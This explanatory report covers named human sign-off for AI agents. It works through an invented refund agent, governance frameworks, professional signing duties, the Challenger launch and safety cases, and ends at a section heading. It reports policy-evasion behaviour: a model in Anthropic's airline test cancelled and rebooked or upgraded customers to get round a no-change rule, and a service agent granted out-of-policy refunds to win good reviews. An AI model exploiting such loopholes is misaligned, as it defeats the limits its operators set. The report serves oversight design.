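# Named human sign-off for AI agents, and when a change in capability should reopen it

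## What a named sign-off is and why agents make it harder

A named sign-off is a written approval from one identified person, the named signer, who is accountable for the decision afterwards. Organisations ask for one before something consequential goes into use, such as a bridge, a payroll system or, more recently, an AI agent. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and uses tools to act over several steps towards a goal.

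Take an online retailer with an agent that handles refunds. It reads customers' orders and issues refunds of up to $50 on its own, at most 40 an hour. Every 8 hours a person checks its log. The retailer is invented, but the settings are ordinary. SimbaVoice's *How AI Agents Handle Refunds and Returns*, a vendor's guide, suggests $50 as a starting limit for routine returns and $100 where the company botched the shipping, with anything larger going to a human. Such agents are common, and they often disappoint. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* covers a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, in which nearly two-thirds had customer-service agents running and 74% had shut one down or rolled one back. (The vendor Sinch commissioned the survey, so some salt is in order.)

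The person who signs off on the refund agent approves how it may operate, not each refund. The approval covers the agent's model and instructions, which orders it can read, how much it can pay out, and how closely it is monitored. The written approval is an attestation, a signed statement that stated conditions hold for a stated system at a stated time. It can therefore become outdated even if it was accurate when signed.

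The signer also accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards. For the refund agent, part of this risk is the money it could wrongly refund between checks. At 40 refunds an hour for 8 hours, it could issue 320 refunds, which at $50 each comes to $16,000. That is the most it could lose before someone notices and stops it, provided the limits work and the person reading the log would spot a bad run of refunds. The figure leaves out harm that has no price, such as showing one customer's order to another. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, assumes that some risk will always remain and asks the organisation to decide whether it can tolerate that much.

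### Approving a deployment and approving an action

Writers on AI agents use "approval" for two things. A deployment approval comes before the agent starts work and covers everything the agent will do within its limits. An action approval covers a single action as it comes up, such as a refund to a particular customer. In this report, a named sign-off is a deployment approval.

Approval before launch and approval of individual actions are often used together. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent for internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It used the scores to decide which actions would need their own approval later. The agent now closes the easiest 60% of requests, such as password resets, with no engineer involved,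 and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For the next 30%, the agent works out a fix and an engineer signs off before it runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%.

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for assessing agents, which has not yet been validated in practice. It rates how much independence an organisation gives an agent on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 2, a human must approve every consequential action. At level 3, where the refund agent belongs, the agent carries out a defined class of actions without individual approval. Moving the refund agent down to level 2 would require someone to decide on a refund every 90 seconds at full load. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook the World Economic Forum wrote with the consultancy Capgemini, warns that checkpoints at high volume risk turning into routine approvals. This is usually called rubber-stamping,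 which means approving something without examining it.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) make a serious case that a system should decide permission for each action when the agent calls a tool, instead of extending broad trust up front. Software can make most of those checks, faster than any human reviewer could. But somebody has to approve the rules it applies. A check that looks at each refund separately would also pass 320 refunds of $49 in a row. Surapani and colleagues themselves list limiting the combined effect of many actions among the main unsolved problems. Cuneo and colleagues make that combined effect part of the deployment decision, which seems right, since no single refund shows it.

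### The parts of an agent

A signer who approves "the refund agent" is approving a combination of parts, of which IMDA lists eight. The table applies them to the retailer's agent, with an invented example of how a change to each could matter.

| Part | In the refund agent | A change that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads a request and picks the next step | The supplier releases a new version that finds gaps in the returns policy |
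| Instructions | The text that sets out its role and the returns policy | Someone adds "keep customers happy", and refunds rise |
| Memory | Notes on earlier customers and cases | The agent starts treating one generous refund as a precedent |
| Planning and reasoning | The steps it works out before acting | A faster setting leads it to skip the delivery-date check |
| Tools | Order lookup and the refund function | The refund function gains a field for choosing which card to pay |
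| Protocols | The standard through which it reaches its tools, such as the Model Context Protocol | A new connection brings in tools that nobody reviewed |
| Controls | The $50 and 40-an-hour limits | An engineer moves a limit out of the code and into the instructions |
| Logging and monitoring | The record a person reads every 8 hours | The log stops recording reasons, so a bad pattern runs for longer |

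Logging differs from the other seven, which directly affect what the agent does. A poorer log mostly changes how long the agent can keep doing something before anyone stops it.

An episode from spring 2026 suggests that people shouldn't focus on the model alone, as they tend to. For six weeks, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic traced the trouble to three unrelated changes in the product around the model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The model's weights, its learned numbers, had not changed. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut delays. Its internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, but users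 noticed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. A caching update on 26 March introduced a bug. The third change was one line in the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, which caused a 3% drop on evaluations, according to the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026). The changes reached different groups of users at different times, so the complaints did not match one another, which probably made the problem harder to diagnose.

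In the table's terms, those were changes to planning, memory and instructions. If a customer had signed off on Claude Code in February and identified it by its model's name, the approval would have looked valid throughout the six weeks, even though the supplier changed the agent three times.

An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody has edited anything. Future Humanism retells a case from IBM in which a customer talked a service agent into an improper refund and then left a good public review. The agent was optimising for good reviews, so it began granting more refunds outside the policy. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* credits the story to Barbara Booth's reporting for CNBC. The story is second-hand and weaker evidence than the Claude Code episode, but it applies uncomfortably well to the retailer, because every one of those refunds could have been under $50.

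### Capability and authority

An agent's capability is what it can do, and its authority is what it has permission to do in a given deployment. The World Economic Forum found in its work with companies that they usually understand capability but struggle to define authority. They can't define it by testing the model, because, as Cuneo and colleagues point out, the same language model can sit behind an assistant that only reads records or an agent that changes them.

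The refund agent has authority to refund up to $50, but its capability depends on where the retailer wrote that limit. If the limit appears only in the instructions, the agent can still send $500, and a persuasive customer or faulty reasoning may lead it to do so. If the refund function rejects amounts over $50, the agent can't send $500 in one payment, though it may be able to in several. SimbaVoice's guide puts the limit in both places. IMDA prefers limits that the system enforces to limits that the agent only reads.

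But code blocks only the workarounds that somebody thought of. Unless the function also tracks the total refunded for each order, the agent could refund a $200 order in four payments of $50.

Anthropic documented behaviour of this kind in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. In the test, the model acted as an airline's customer-service worker under a policy that forbade changes to basic economy bookings. It was expected to refuse a change, but it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In other runs it moved the customer to a higher cabin, where the rules allowed changes, and then changed the flight. Nobody had told it to look for such workarounds. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that it was meant to rule out any way of making a change.

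The airline's written rules had stayed the same until that rewording, but once a model could find those routes, the rules permitted more than their writers had meant. A signer who compared only the original airline test scores before swapping one model for the other would have had little warning, because Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected faults in the test, including its handling of the loopholes, the scores were 87.8% and 77.4%.

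An agent's action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Its autonomy is how far it decides its own steps without human direction. The refund agent has a small action-space (look up an order, refund up to $50) and a good deal of autonomy within it, since nobody reviews a refund before it is paid. Either can grow without the other. For example, adding a tool for emailing customers would widen the agent's action-space without changing its autonomy, while replacing a step-by-step returns procedure with "use your judgement" would raise its autonomy without adding a tool.

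IMDA gives "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for action-space. The two are worth separating because, in the airline case, the agent's permissions did not change but it could do more with them.

### Why a single approval suits a bridge better

A licensed engineer signs and seals a design to certify that it meets the required standard. This works for a bridge because the bridge stays close to the design. Steel fatigues and traffic grows, but inspectors check for these changes, and suppliers don't suddenly replace parts of the bridge.

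An agent's parts often change like that. Software teams usually check whether old calls still work after an update, but an update can pass that test and still widen what the agent may do, as when the refund function gains an optional field for the card to pay. *SchemaCaps* (2026), a study of updates to the tools that agents call, proposes requiring fresh approval only when a tool's published description shows such a widening. On the tools in the study, this rule produced 645 approval requests in 21 months, or about seven a week. Requiring approval for every change to the description would have produced roughly twice as many. A retailer with two tools would face far fewer requests, but it would also miss some changes, since the rule can't detect a change in a tool's behavior if the description stays the same. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories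 between November 2024 and February 2026.

A signer also cannot rely on tests the way an engineer relies on load calculations. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that a sandbox, a closed test environment, cannot fully reproduce live conditions. Tests can also contain errors. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* describes an older version of the airline test, whose tasks include processing refunds, and warns that 24 of its 50 tasks have known problems such as wrong answer keys. Even a sound test checks only for the failures its designers imagined. In the Opus 4.5 case, the workaround counted as a failure only because the model's way of helping "was unanticipated", according to Anthropic's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*.

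Not every change needs a new signature, and a signer who gets seven requests a week may soon stop reading them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a change matters to an approval only if it affects something the approval depended on. A large event outside the agent may have no effect on the approval, while a small edit to a configuration file may invalidate it.

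Other practices already cover parts of this. A change advisory board is a group that reviews proposed changes to IT systems before they go live. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A model card is a short document giving a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. None of these was designed for an agent that its supplier can change at any time. Borrowing from them still leaves open which changes to an agent should reopen its approval, and whether a personal signature leads to a better decision or only settles who is held responsible if something goes wrong.

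## Who signs, and what the signature commits them to

Other fields have long required one person to put their name to work done by many. Four of those roles are useful comparisons for the refund agent's signer because each commits the person to something different.

In the United States, a licensed engineer stamps drawings with a personal seal. States write their own rules, using as a template the *Model Law* (2023) from NCEES, the national council of licensing boards. Engineers may seal only work that they prepared or had in their "responsible charge", meaning under their direct control and personal supervision. In a US federal agency, a senior executive known as the authorizing official decides whether a computer system may operate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the rules for that decision in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and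 Organizations*.

In the UK, a bank appointing a senior manager must send regulators a Statement of Responsibilities listing the areas that person will manage, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility*. The fourth role comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its quarterly and annual reports.

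| Role | What the person affirms | Competence required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed engineer | They prepared the work or directly supervised it | A licence, which takes education, exams and experience, and competence in the particular field | The licensing board can reprimand or fine them, or suspend or revoke the licence |
| Authorizing official | The risk of running the system is acceptable | Enough seniority to understand and accept the risk | None in the framework itself, so discipline is up to the agency |
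| UK senior manager | They are responsible for stated areas of the firm | Regulators' approval before taking the job | A fine or a ban, if they failed to take reasonable steps |
| Certifying company officer | To their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and they have evaluated the controls behind it | None beyond holding the post | Up to 10 years in prison for knowingly certifying a false report, or 20 if they did so wilfully |

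The penalties apply to different failings. The criminal penalty under Sarbanes-Oxley requires knowledge, so it does not reach an officer who carelessly believed false figures. An engineer can lose a licence for negligence, or for sealing work they never supervised, even if the structure doesn't fail. A UK senior manager can also be penalised for carelessness, but only if there was misconduct at the firm. The FCA's test, as set out in Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services News and Views Issue 50*, also requires that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned and did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take.

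The burden of proof also differs. The regulator has to show that a senior manager fell short, according to *SMCR Duty of Responsibility*, by the training company Skillcast. Engineers in North Carolina have to show that they really were in charge, according to *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation from the state's licensing board. The engineers' rule seems better for the refund agent because it gives the signer a reason to keep the evidence.

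If the retailer copied the engineer's seal, its signer would have to claim they had supervised the making of a model the company only rents. An authorizing official's signature fits better. It would mean the signer knows and accepts that the agent could wrongly pay out $16,000 between checks.

A different advantage of the senior manager's statement is that it covers an area of the business, including any agent that nobody submitted for approval. This matters because staff can now set up agents themselves. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, an article sponsored by Cisco, reports that one specialist at a June 2026 roundtable on financial risk described a widening gap between formal governance and what people do at their desks. If the retailer's customer-service team builds a second agent without seeking approval, nobody will have signed off on it, but the person responsible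 for customer service will still be accountable for it.

It is less clear what that person would have to do. The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, looked at AI in retail finance. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent wanted to change the accountability model. People generally consider the model robust where AI supports a human's decision, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). But the law firm CMS's *The Mills Review* notes that it remains an open question what counts as "reasonable steps" when the AI acts more independently.

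### What makes a signature more than a name

North Carolina's rules for engineers are a good guide to what a signer needs. According to Evans, an engineer in responsible charge must know the scope and limits of the work, have the authority to change or reject it both during the work and at the end, and be able to answer questions about the decisions made. A signer who can't answer such questions has done little more than sign a form. A company could check this in ten minutes by asking, for example, why the refund limit is $50 and not $100, or what happens if a customer asks for four refunds on one order.

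The people senior enough to accept a loss for the company often don't know how agents fail. NIST puts seniority first, describing authorizing officials as people who typically control the system's budget or run the operation it supports. The US defence department also expects technical knowledge. DoD Cyber Exchange's *Authorizing Official/Designated Representative* lists countermeasures for security risks and how to buy technology securely among the things an authorizing official should know. The engineers' association NSPE would go further and hold anyone who deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety to the standards of an engineering licence. NSPE has an interest in that requirement because its members already have the licence, and a licence would be excessive for a $50 refund.

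The signer also needs evidence from people other than those who want the agent approved. Under NIST's framework, other staff assess the system, and the authorizing official decides how independent those assessors must be. The official also cannot be the system's owner, according to *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems*, revolveruk30's notes on the framework.

That separates the official from the people running the system, but the official may still have a deadline to meet, because the executive whose operation needs the system may also serve as its authorizing official. Suppose the retailer's head of customer service has promised the board lower costs by Christmas. She may know more about refunds than anyone else in the company, but she is a poor choice to decide in December whether the agent is ready. It would be safer for her to vouch for the returns policy and for somebody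 without that target to accept the risk.

Time matters for a similar reason. An engineer in responsible charge follows the work as it develops and can object while changes are still easy to make. An executive who first sees the file the afternoon before launch may be able to read it, but any objection would delay the launch, so the pressure to sign is at its highest, even if nobody mentions it.

### The Challenger refusal

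Under NIST's framework, an authorizing official can deny permission to operate. Having the formal power to refuse may not be enough, as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger showed.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rocket joints would not work in the cold. They advised against any launch below 53°F, and the forecast was far colder. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and after a private discussion Thiokol's managers reversed it.

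NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it. His superior, Joe Kilminster, signed it in Utah and faxed it to Florida. A joint in the right-hand booster failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

McDonald knew the rocket, had heard the engineers' evidence, and was willing to say no to his company's customer, which is most of what a signer needs. But NASA only needed someone at Thiokol to sign, so when McDonald refused, someone else there signed instead.

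The fax also did not mention McDonald's refusal. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation, or that its engineers still objected. They had a signed approval from the contractor. If the fax had included McDonald's refusal and his reasons, somebody higher up might have asked about it.

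An organisation approving AI agents could easily do the same. If a named signer refuses, the refusal should stay in the record, and anyone who signs instead should have to read it and answer its reasons in writing. Engineers in North Carolina have a stronger duty. Evans explains that if someone overrules their judgement and this endangers the public, they must warn their employer or client and the regulators. NIST forbids an authorizing official to delegate the acceptance of risk, so a busy executive cannot leave that decision to a subordinate. The rule would not necessarily stop an agency from appointing a more agreeable official.

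Personal consequences can also discourage people from refusing to sign. After McDonald told the commission what had happened, Thiokol took him off his job and reversed that decision only under pressure from Congress. Signers may be more careful if they expect trouble for approving a bad agent, but they may sign anyway if they expect trouble for blocking a popular one.

Challenger is a single case, and it is famous because the person who refused to sign was right. Nobody keeps a list of launches that went fine after someone refused, so an organisation can't learn from Challenger how often to side with an objector. The case is still a strong argument for making sure the people deciding know that someone has objected.

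### Who signs for an agent

The World Economic Forum's playbook requires three named owners for every agent. The deployment owner defines the agent's job and answers for its results. The accountable risk owner approves its initial authority and any later increase. The on-call operations owner supervises it while it runs and steps in when it crosses a limit. The deployment owner and the risk owner sign before launch, along with security or compliance staff if the level of risk requires it.

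If the refund agent wrongly pays out its full $16,000 one night, each of the three owners can blame another with some justification. The operations owner should have been watching, the risk owner had accepted that this could happen, and the deployment owner answers for what the agent does. The playbook gives the deployment owner final accountability for the release, but that is also the person most likely to want the agent running.

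The risk owner is the better candidate to sign for accepting the residual risk. The role is close to NIST's authorizing official and has a say over every later expansion of the agent's authority. The weak point is what happens if the risk owner refuses, because the playbook leaves each organisation to decide how to settle a disagreement between the operations owner and the risk owner when speed and risk conflict. If a senior executive with a launch date to meet decides alone, the retailer has recreated the arrangement under which McDonald was overruled.

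Singapore's framework, published by IMDA, divides the work among groups. Senior staff, whom it calls "key decision makers", choose the permitted uses and limit what data agents can reach. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, while cybersecurity teams set basic protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users take the training, follow the rules and report problems. This is a sensible division of labour, and IMDA offers it only as an illustration. But it doesn't identify who should sign, since the "key decision makers" alone could be anyone from a board member to a department head.

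One of IMDA's case studies comes closer. PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the job suits the agents and remains accountable for their responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls, and the team that built the system watches for changes in the model so that users don't have to. But PwC has an easier job than the retailer, because a specialist reviews each draft before anyone relies on it, while the refund agent sends the money before anyone checks its decision.

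### One signer or several

The argument for several signers is that no one person controls everything that can go wrong. Participants in the June roundtable made this point about banks, where one process may draw on identity checks, fraud signals and product information from different departments. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure* says that making a single owner accountable often gives the job to someone with little control over the outcome. Cisco's sponsorship warrants some caution about the article's strong support for technical controls, but its criticism of single ownership is plausible.

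In North Carolina, two or more engineers can certify the same work if each notes under the seal which subject they are responsible for. The retailer could split its sign-off the same way. A payments engineer would attest that the refund function rejects anything over $50, and the operations lead would attest that someone reads the log every 8 hours.

Both statements could be true, but neither includes the $16,000 figure, which depends on both. Likewise, four $50 refunds on one order may be outside what either the person responsible for the payment code or the person responsible for the returns policy signed for. If everyone signs only for their own part, nobody has accepted the risk that the parts create together.

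Specialists should each attest to the facts they can check, and one named signer should decide whether the agent as a whole is good enough to run. NIST's approach is close to this. One official normally accepts the risk after reviewing other people's assessments, though NIST allows co-authorizing officials if they document their agreement. NIST also recognises that an authorizing official may have too narrow a view, so it requires the official to consult whoever oversees risk across the organisation before deciding.

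Similarly, chief executives often ask managers to certify their own divisions' accounts before certifying the whole company's. This shows who vouched for what, though whether it improves the accounts is an empirical question. The danger is that the chief executive starts to treat the managers' signatures as the evidence. Questioning the signer is again a useful check, because someone who can explain only that five colleagues had already signed has accepted little responsibility.

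Naming a single signer also creates a problem when that person changes jobs. The FCA expects a firm to send a revised statement of a senior manager's responsibilities when they change significantly, such as when a prescribed responsibility passes to someone else. The retailer needs an equivalent rule, or it will eventually find that the person answerable for its refund agent has left.

### When the signer cannot inspect the model

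The retailer's signer approves a model that somebody else built and that the retailer can't inspect or correct. Engineers also approve other people's work, but under conditions the retailer can't meet. Utah lets an engineer seal plans prepared by someone exempt from licensing if the engineer reviews them thoroughly and makes any necessary corrections, according to the rule's text on Counsel Stack. New Mexico lets an engineer sign plans they did not prepare if another licensed engineer has sealed them and the signer, or staff under the signer's direct supervision, has reviewed them.

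A retailer can't correct a model's weights, and no licensed person at the supplier has certified them for use at the retailer's refund desk. The supplier may publish a lot about the model, but it writes for all its customers and knows nothing about the retailer's returns policy.

Engineering boards allow engineers to use AI whose inner workings they can't see. In 2025 NCEES adopted a position statement that says the engineer stays responsible and must independently check the AI's output before using it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passes the statement on to licensees as guidance, since Idaho has not made it law. North Carolina's guidelines are stricter and require the work to be reproducible without AI.

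Those rules work because the engineer checks the result before anyone builds from it. The refund agent's signer can't do that, since the approval covers thousands of refunds that customers haven't requested yet. The signer has to judge the agent's process from a sample of its past work, which is probably the largest difference between sealing a drawing and signing off on an agent.

A deployer that gets an agent from a supplier is still responsible for the decision to use it. NIST's authorizing officials can issue an "authorization to use" for an external provider's system, which makes them responsible for using it. IMDA also holds the deploying organisation accountable for what its agents do. It recommends that contracts set out each party's responsibilities, including security, data protection and any performance guarantees. The deployer should also get disclosures about the agent's capabilities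 and logs of its tool calls. If a supplier won't provide enough, IMDA suggests finding an alternative, building the agent in-house or giving the supplier's agent a more limited role.

The World Economic Forum usefully separates the supplier's responsibilities from the deployer's. Developers document the agent's capabilities, known limits and intended use, and the deployer decides what authority to give it. In the retailer's case, the supplier would vouch for the description of the model, and the signer for the decision to let the agent spend money.

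The signer can then rely on the parts the retailer controls. If the refund function enforces the $50 limit, the hourly cap and a total for each order, the most the agent can pay out stays the same even if the model is much worse than its supplier claims. If the agent can read only the order it is handling, it can't reveal anyone else's. A signer can check these limits without understanding the model. To judge whether the agent gives refunds to the right people, the signer still depends on tests and on what the supplier says about the model.

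Both can go out of date without the retailer doing anything. NIST warns that changes by external providers can be difficult to detect, and the Claude Code episode shows how long they can take to trace. The retailer should try to get a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes in advance, including changes to the instructions and settings around the model. A small retailer may not have the bargaining power, in which case its signer should assume that the model can change on any day and approve only what would still be tolerable if it did.

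## The evidence a signer relies on: model cards, authorization records and safety cases

In most of the documents they publish, suppliers describe an AI system but don't judge whether a particular company should run it. A signer can therefore receive a thick file about the refund agent that contains no reason to approve the agent.

### What the supplier's documents cover

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. It describes a model's training data, test results and limits. Others have since extended the idea to system cards and agent cards. A system card covers an application built on the model, including its risks and the safeguards against them. An agent card lists an agent's components, tools, memory and intended behaviour. The World Economic Forum compares all three in its playbook and finds that none records how much authority an agent has in a particular job.

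A model card might warn the refund agent's signer that the model confuses delivery dates, and an agent card would show that the agent can call the refund function. But neither would explain the $50 limit, name the person who answers for the agent, or record that anyone had agreed to risk $16,000 between checks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would vouch for how an agent behaves. A certificate would identify who vouches for the agent's behavior, but it would not mean that anyone at the retailer had accepted the risk.

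Often the signer won't get a card for the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents what the public could find out about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Only four had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One passage of the paper counts two.) For 25 of the 30, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 the researchers found no information on testing by outsiders. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Agents for business workflows, the group the refund agent belongs to, had the highest share of missing entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents.

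The index covers only public information, and a business customer may get more by asking. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments, so some of the gaps may be in the index and not in the developers' practice. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition, also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety. The two editions chose their agents differently, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure is improving.

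HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, shows what evidence a retailer might have. According to Staufer and colleagues, Breeze went through penetration testing, in which outsiders try to break in, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. The product chooses the underlying model automatically. It requires human approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it, so a signer who knew only the default would wrongly assume that a person approves every action.

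### An authorization record

To address the gap, the World Economic Forum proposes a seven-section document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one agent in one workflow, so a retailer that used the same agent for refunds and supplier invoices would need two.

| Section | What it records | For the refund agent | State before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's job, its boundaries and a named deployment owner | It handles refunds and nothing else | Complete |
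| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, types of data and jurisdictions | It reads orders and customers' addresses | Complete |
| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do alone, may do with approval and may never do | It pays up to $50 alone and passes larger requests to a person | Complete |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of holding the agent to section C | The refund function rejects larger amounts, and someone has tested the off switch | Working in the live system |
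| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and the results it would need before its authority grows | Its scores on sample refunds, with the version that earned them | Release thresholds met |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent does, what goes wrong and what changes | The log, with the starting settings as its first entry | Switched on |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Approvals, review dates and the events that reopen approval | The risk owner's signature and the next review date | Signed |

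All seven sections therefore matter before release, though section F has only just begun by then. The deployment owner and the risk owner, who both sign before launch, also approve a draft at the end of the design stage. This makes it less likely that an executive first opens the file on the afternoon before launch.

Under section D, no critical limit may depend solely on one AI system checking another, and some retailers would fail this rule. The retailer would not pass if its only protection against a run of bad refunds were a second model reading the first one's decisions.

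The profile supplies most of what the cards lack, including permissions, an owner and a signature. It does less to show why the signature is justified. Section E requires the agent to reach a set score on its tests, but a signer can't tell from a score of 95% on sample refunds how much the agent could lose overnight. A team could fill in every section properly without explaining how the contents show that the risk is worth taking. The Forum presents the profile as an early contribution to a standard.

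### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case provides the missing explanation. It starts with the conclusion the signer needs, called the top claim, and breaks it into smaller claims that are each simple enough to check.

The refund agent's top claim is that wrong refunds stay under $20,000 before anyone notices. This is a claim about exposure, the most harm an agent could do before someone notices and stops it. The argument for it is the sum from earlier:

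$50 a refund × 40 refunds an hour × 8 hours = $16,000

Counting every refund as wrong makes the sum pessimistic. The sum is valid only if four smaller claims are true. Each claim needs evidence, and each faces objections that would defeat it, which safety engineers call defeaters.

| Claim | Evidence | An objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No refund is over $50 | An engineer tries to send $50.01 and the function rejects it | The function checks the number but ignores the currency |
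| 2. The agent pays at most 40 refunds an hour | An engineer sends it several hundred requests in an hour and counts the payments | The limit applies to each copy of the agent, and the retailer runs two copies in December |
| 3. Someone stops a bad run within 8 hours | Records of completed checks, and drills with wrong refunds planted in the log | The person on the night shift skims the log |
| 4. The agent has no other way to pay out | A list of its tools and permissions | It can also issue store credit |

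The margin is $4,000. It is gone, and the loss reaches $20,000, if the limit per refund rises to $62.50, the hourly limit rises to 50 refunds or the time between checks rises to 10 hours, with the other two unchanged. Details of the code can also use up some of the margin. For example, if the hourly limit resets on the hour, an eight-hour bad run that starts at 9:59 falls across nine clock hours and could contain 360 refunds, worth $18,000.

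The argument depends most on the third claim. Code enforces the $50 and the 40, and an engineer can test both in an afternoon, but the 8 hours depends on a person checking on time and paying attention. If the check is two hours late, the claim fails. If the reader is on time but misses the problem, the run continues to the next check and could cost $32,000. If the reader catches nine bad runs in ten, the tenth could still exceed $20,000, and a signer who had read only the top claim would not know that.

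Drills can show how good the reader is, but it takes many of them, and three successful drills before launch would prove very little. Someone who catches only 90% of bad runs would still pass 29 drills in a row about 5% of the time. A retailer that ran one drill a day would therefore need about a month of perfect results before it could be fairly confident that the reader catches more than 90%.

Relying less on the reader may be cheaper. The retailer could make the agent pause after 320 refunds until someone confirms that they have read the log. A late check would then delay customers' refunds without adding to the loss, so the claim would no longer depend on anyone reading the log on time. The drills would still be useful, because a careless reader could click "confirm" anyway.

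The case supports only its top claim. It would still hold if the agent split a large refund into several small ones or leaked a customer's address. If the signer cares about either, someone has to write another claim and find evidence for it. The signer also has to decide whether $20,000 is an acceptable loss, since the case can't establish that, and section G of the profile is the place to record the decision.

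### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case describes the agent as it was when the case was written. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains a way to keep safety cases current that comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Engineers attach a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold, to a claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, they treat the claim as false. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed similar "dynamic" safety cases for advanced AI in 2024.

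The indicators for the refund agent could be simple. The first two claims need a record of the largest refund paid and a count of refunds in any 60 minutes, across every copy of the agent. The third needs the hours since the last completed check and the share of planted refunds that the reader finds. For the fourth, the finance team could compare the money leaving the retailer's accounts with the refunds in the log, since a payment by another route would show up as a difference. If a check runs late, the system flags the third claim and the top claim that rests on it, and the signer doesn't have to reread the evidence on the $50 limit.

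The thresholds should leave time to act. An alert at 10 hours would arrive just as the top claim failed. Moving it to nine hours would give the retailer an hour to find someone to read the log. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, says that a vehicle in service should never rely on an argument that has become invalid. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a similar margin for an AI assistant, whose developer keeps attacking its own safeguards after release and must respond before the estimated risk passes a set limit.

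Indicators of this kind can only pass or fail. If a reader who used to find every planted refund now finds most of them, the indicator still passes until the share drops below the threshold. Months of good results also have no effect until people review the case. The method in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* is meant to fix this by adjusting the confidence in a claim as data come in. For four claims about refunds, a monthly check of the trend would probably be enough.

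More seriously, a change can undermine a claim before any indicator changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, warns that engineers cannot assume evidence from one configuration is still valid after a material change. If the retailer's supplier swaps the model tonight, all the indicators will look normal tomorrow. But the reader passed the drills on logs that the old model wrote, and may miss more bad refunds if the new model gives more persuasive reasons for them. So the case should also list which parts of the agent each piece of evidence depended on. A new model would then flag the third claim but not the first two, because the refund function rejects a $51 refund whichever model requests it.

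Few people seem to work this way yet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked claims to monitoring in use and to decisions about what to do next. Developers' commitments can be vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release, and the reviewers wanted more detail on what would make an update necessary. A signer should want the same detail, since the current wording would allow the developer never to update its safety cases.

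### The Nimrod safety case

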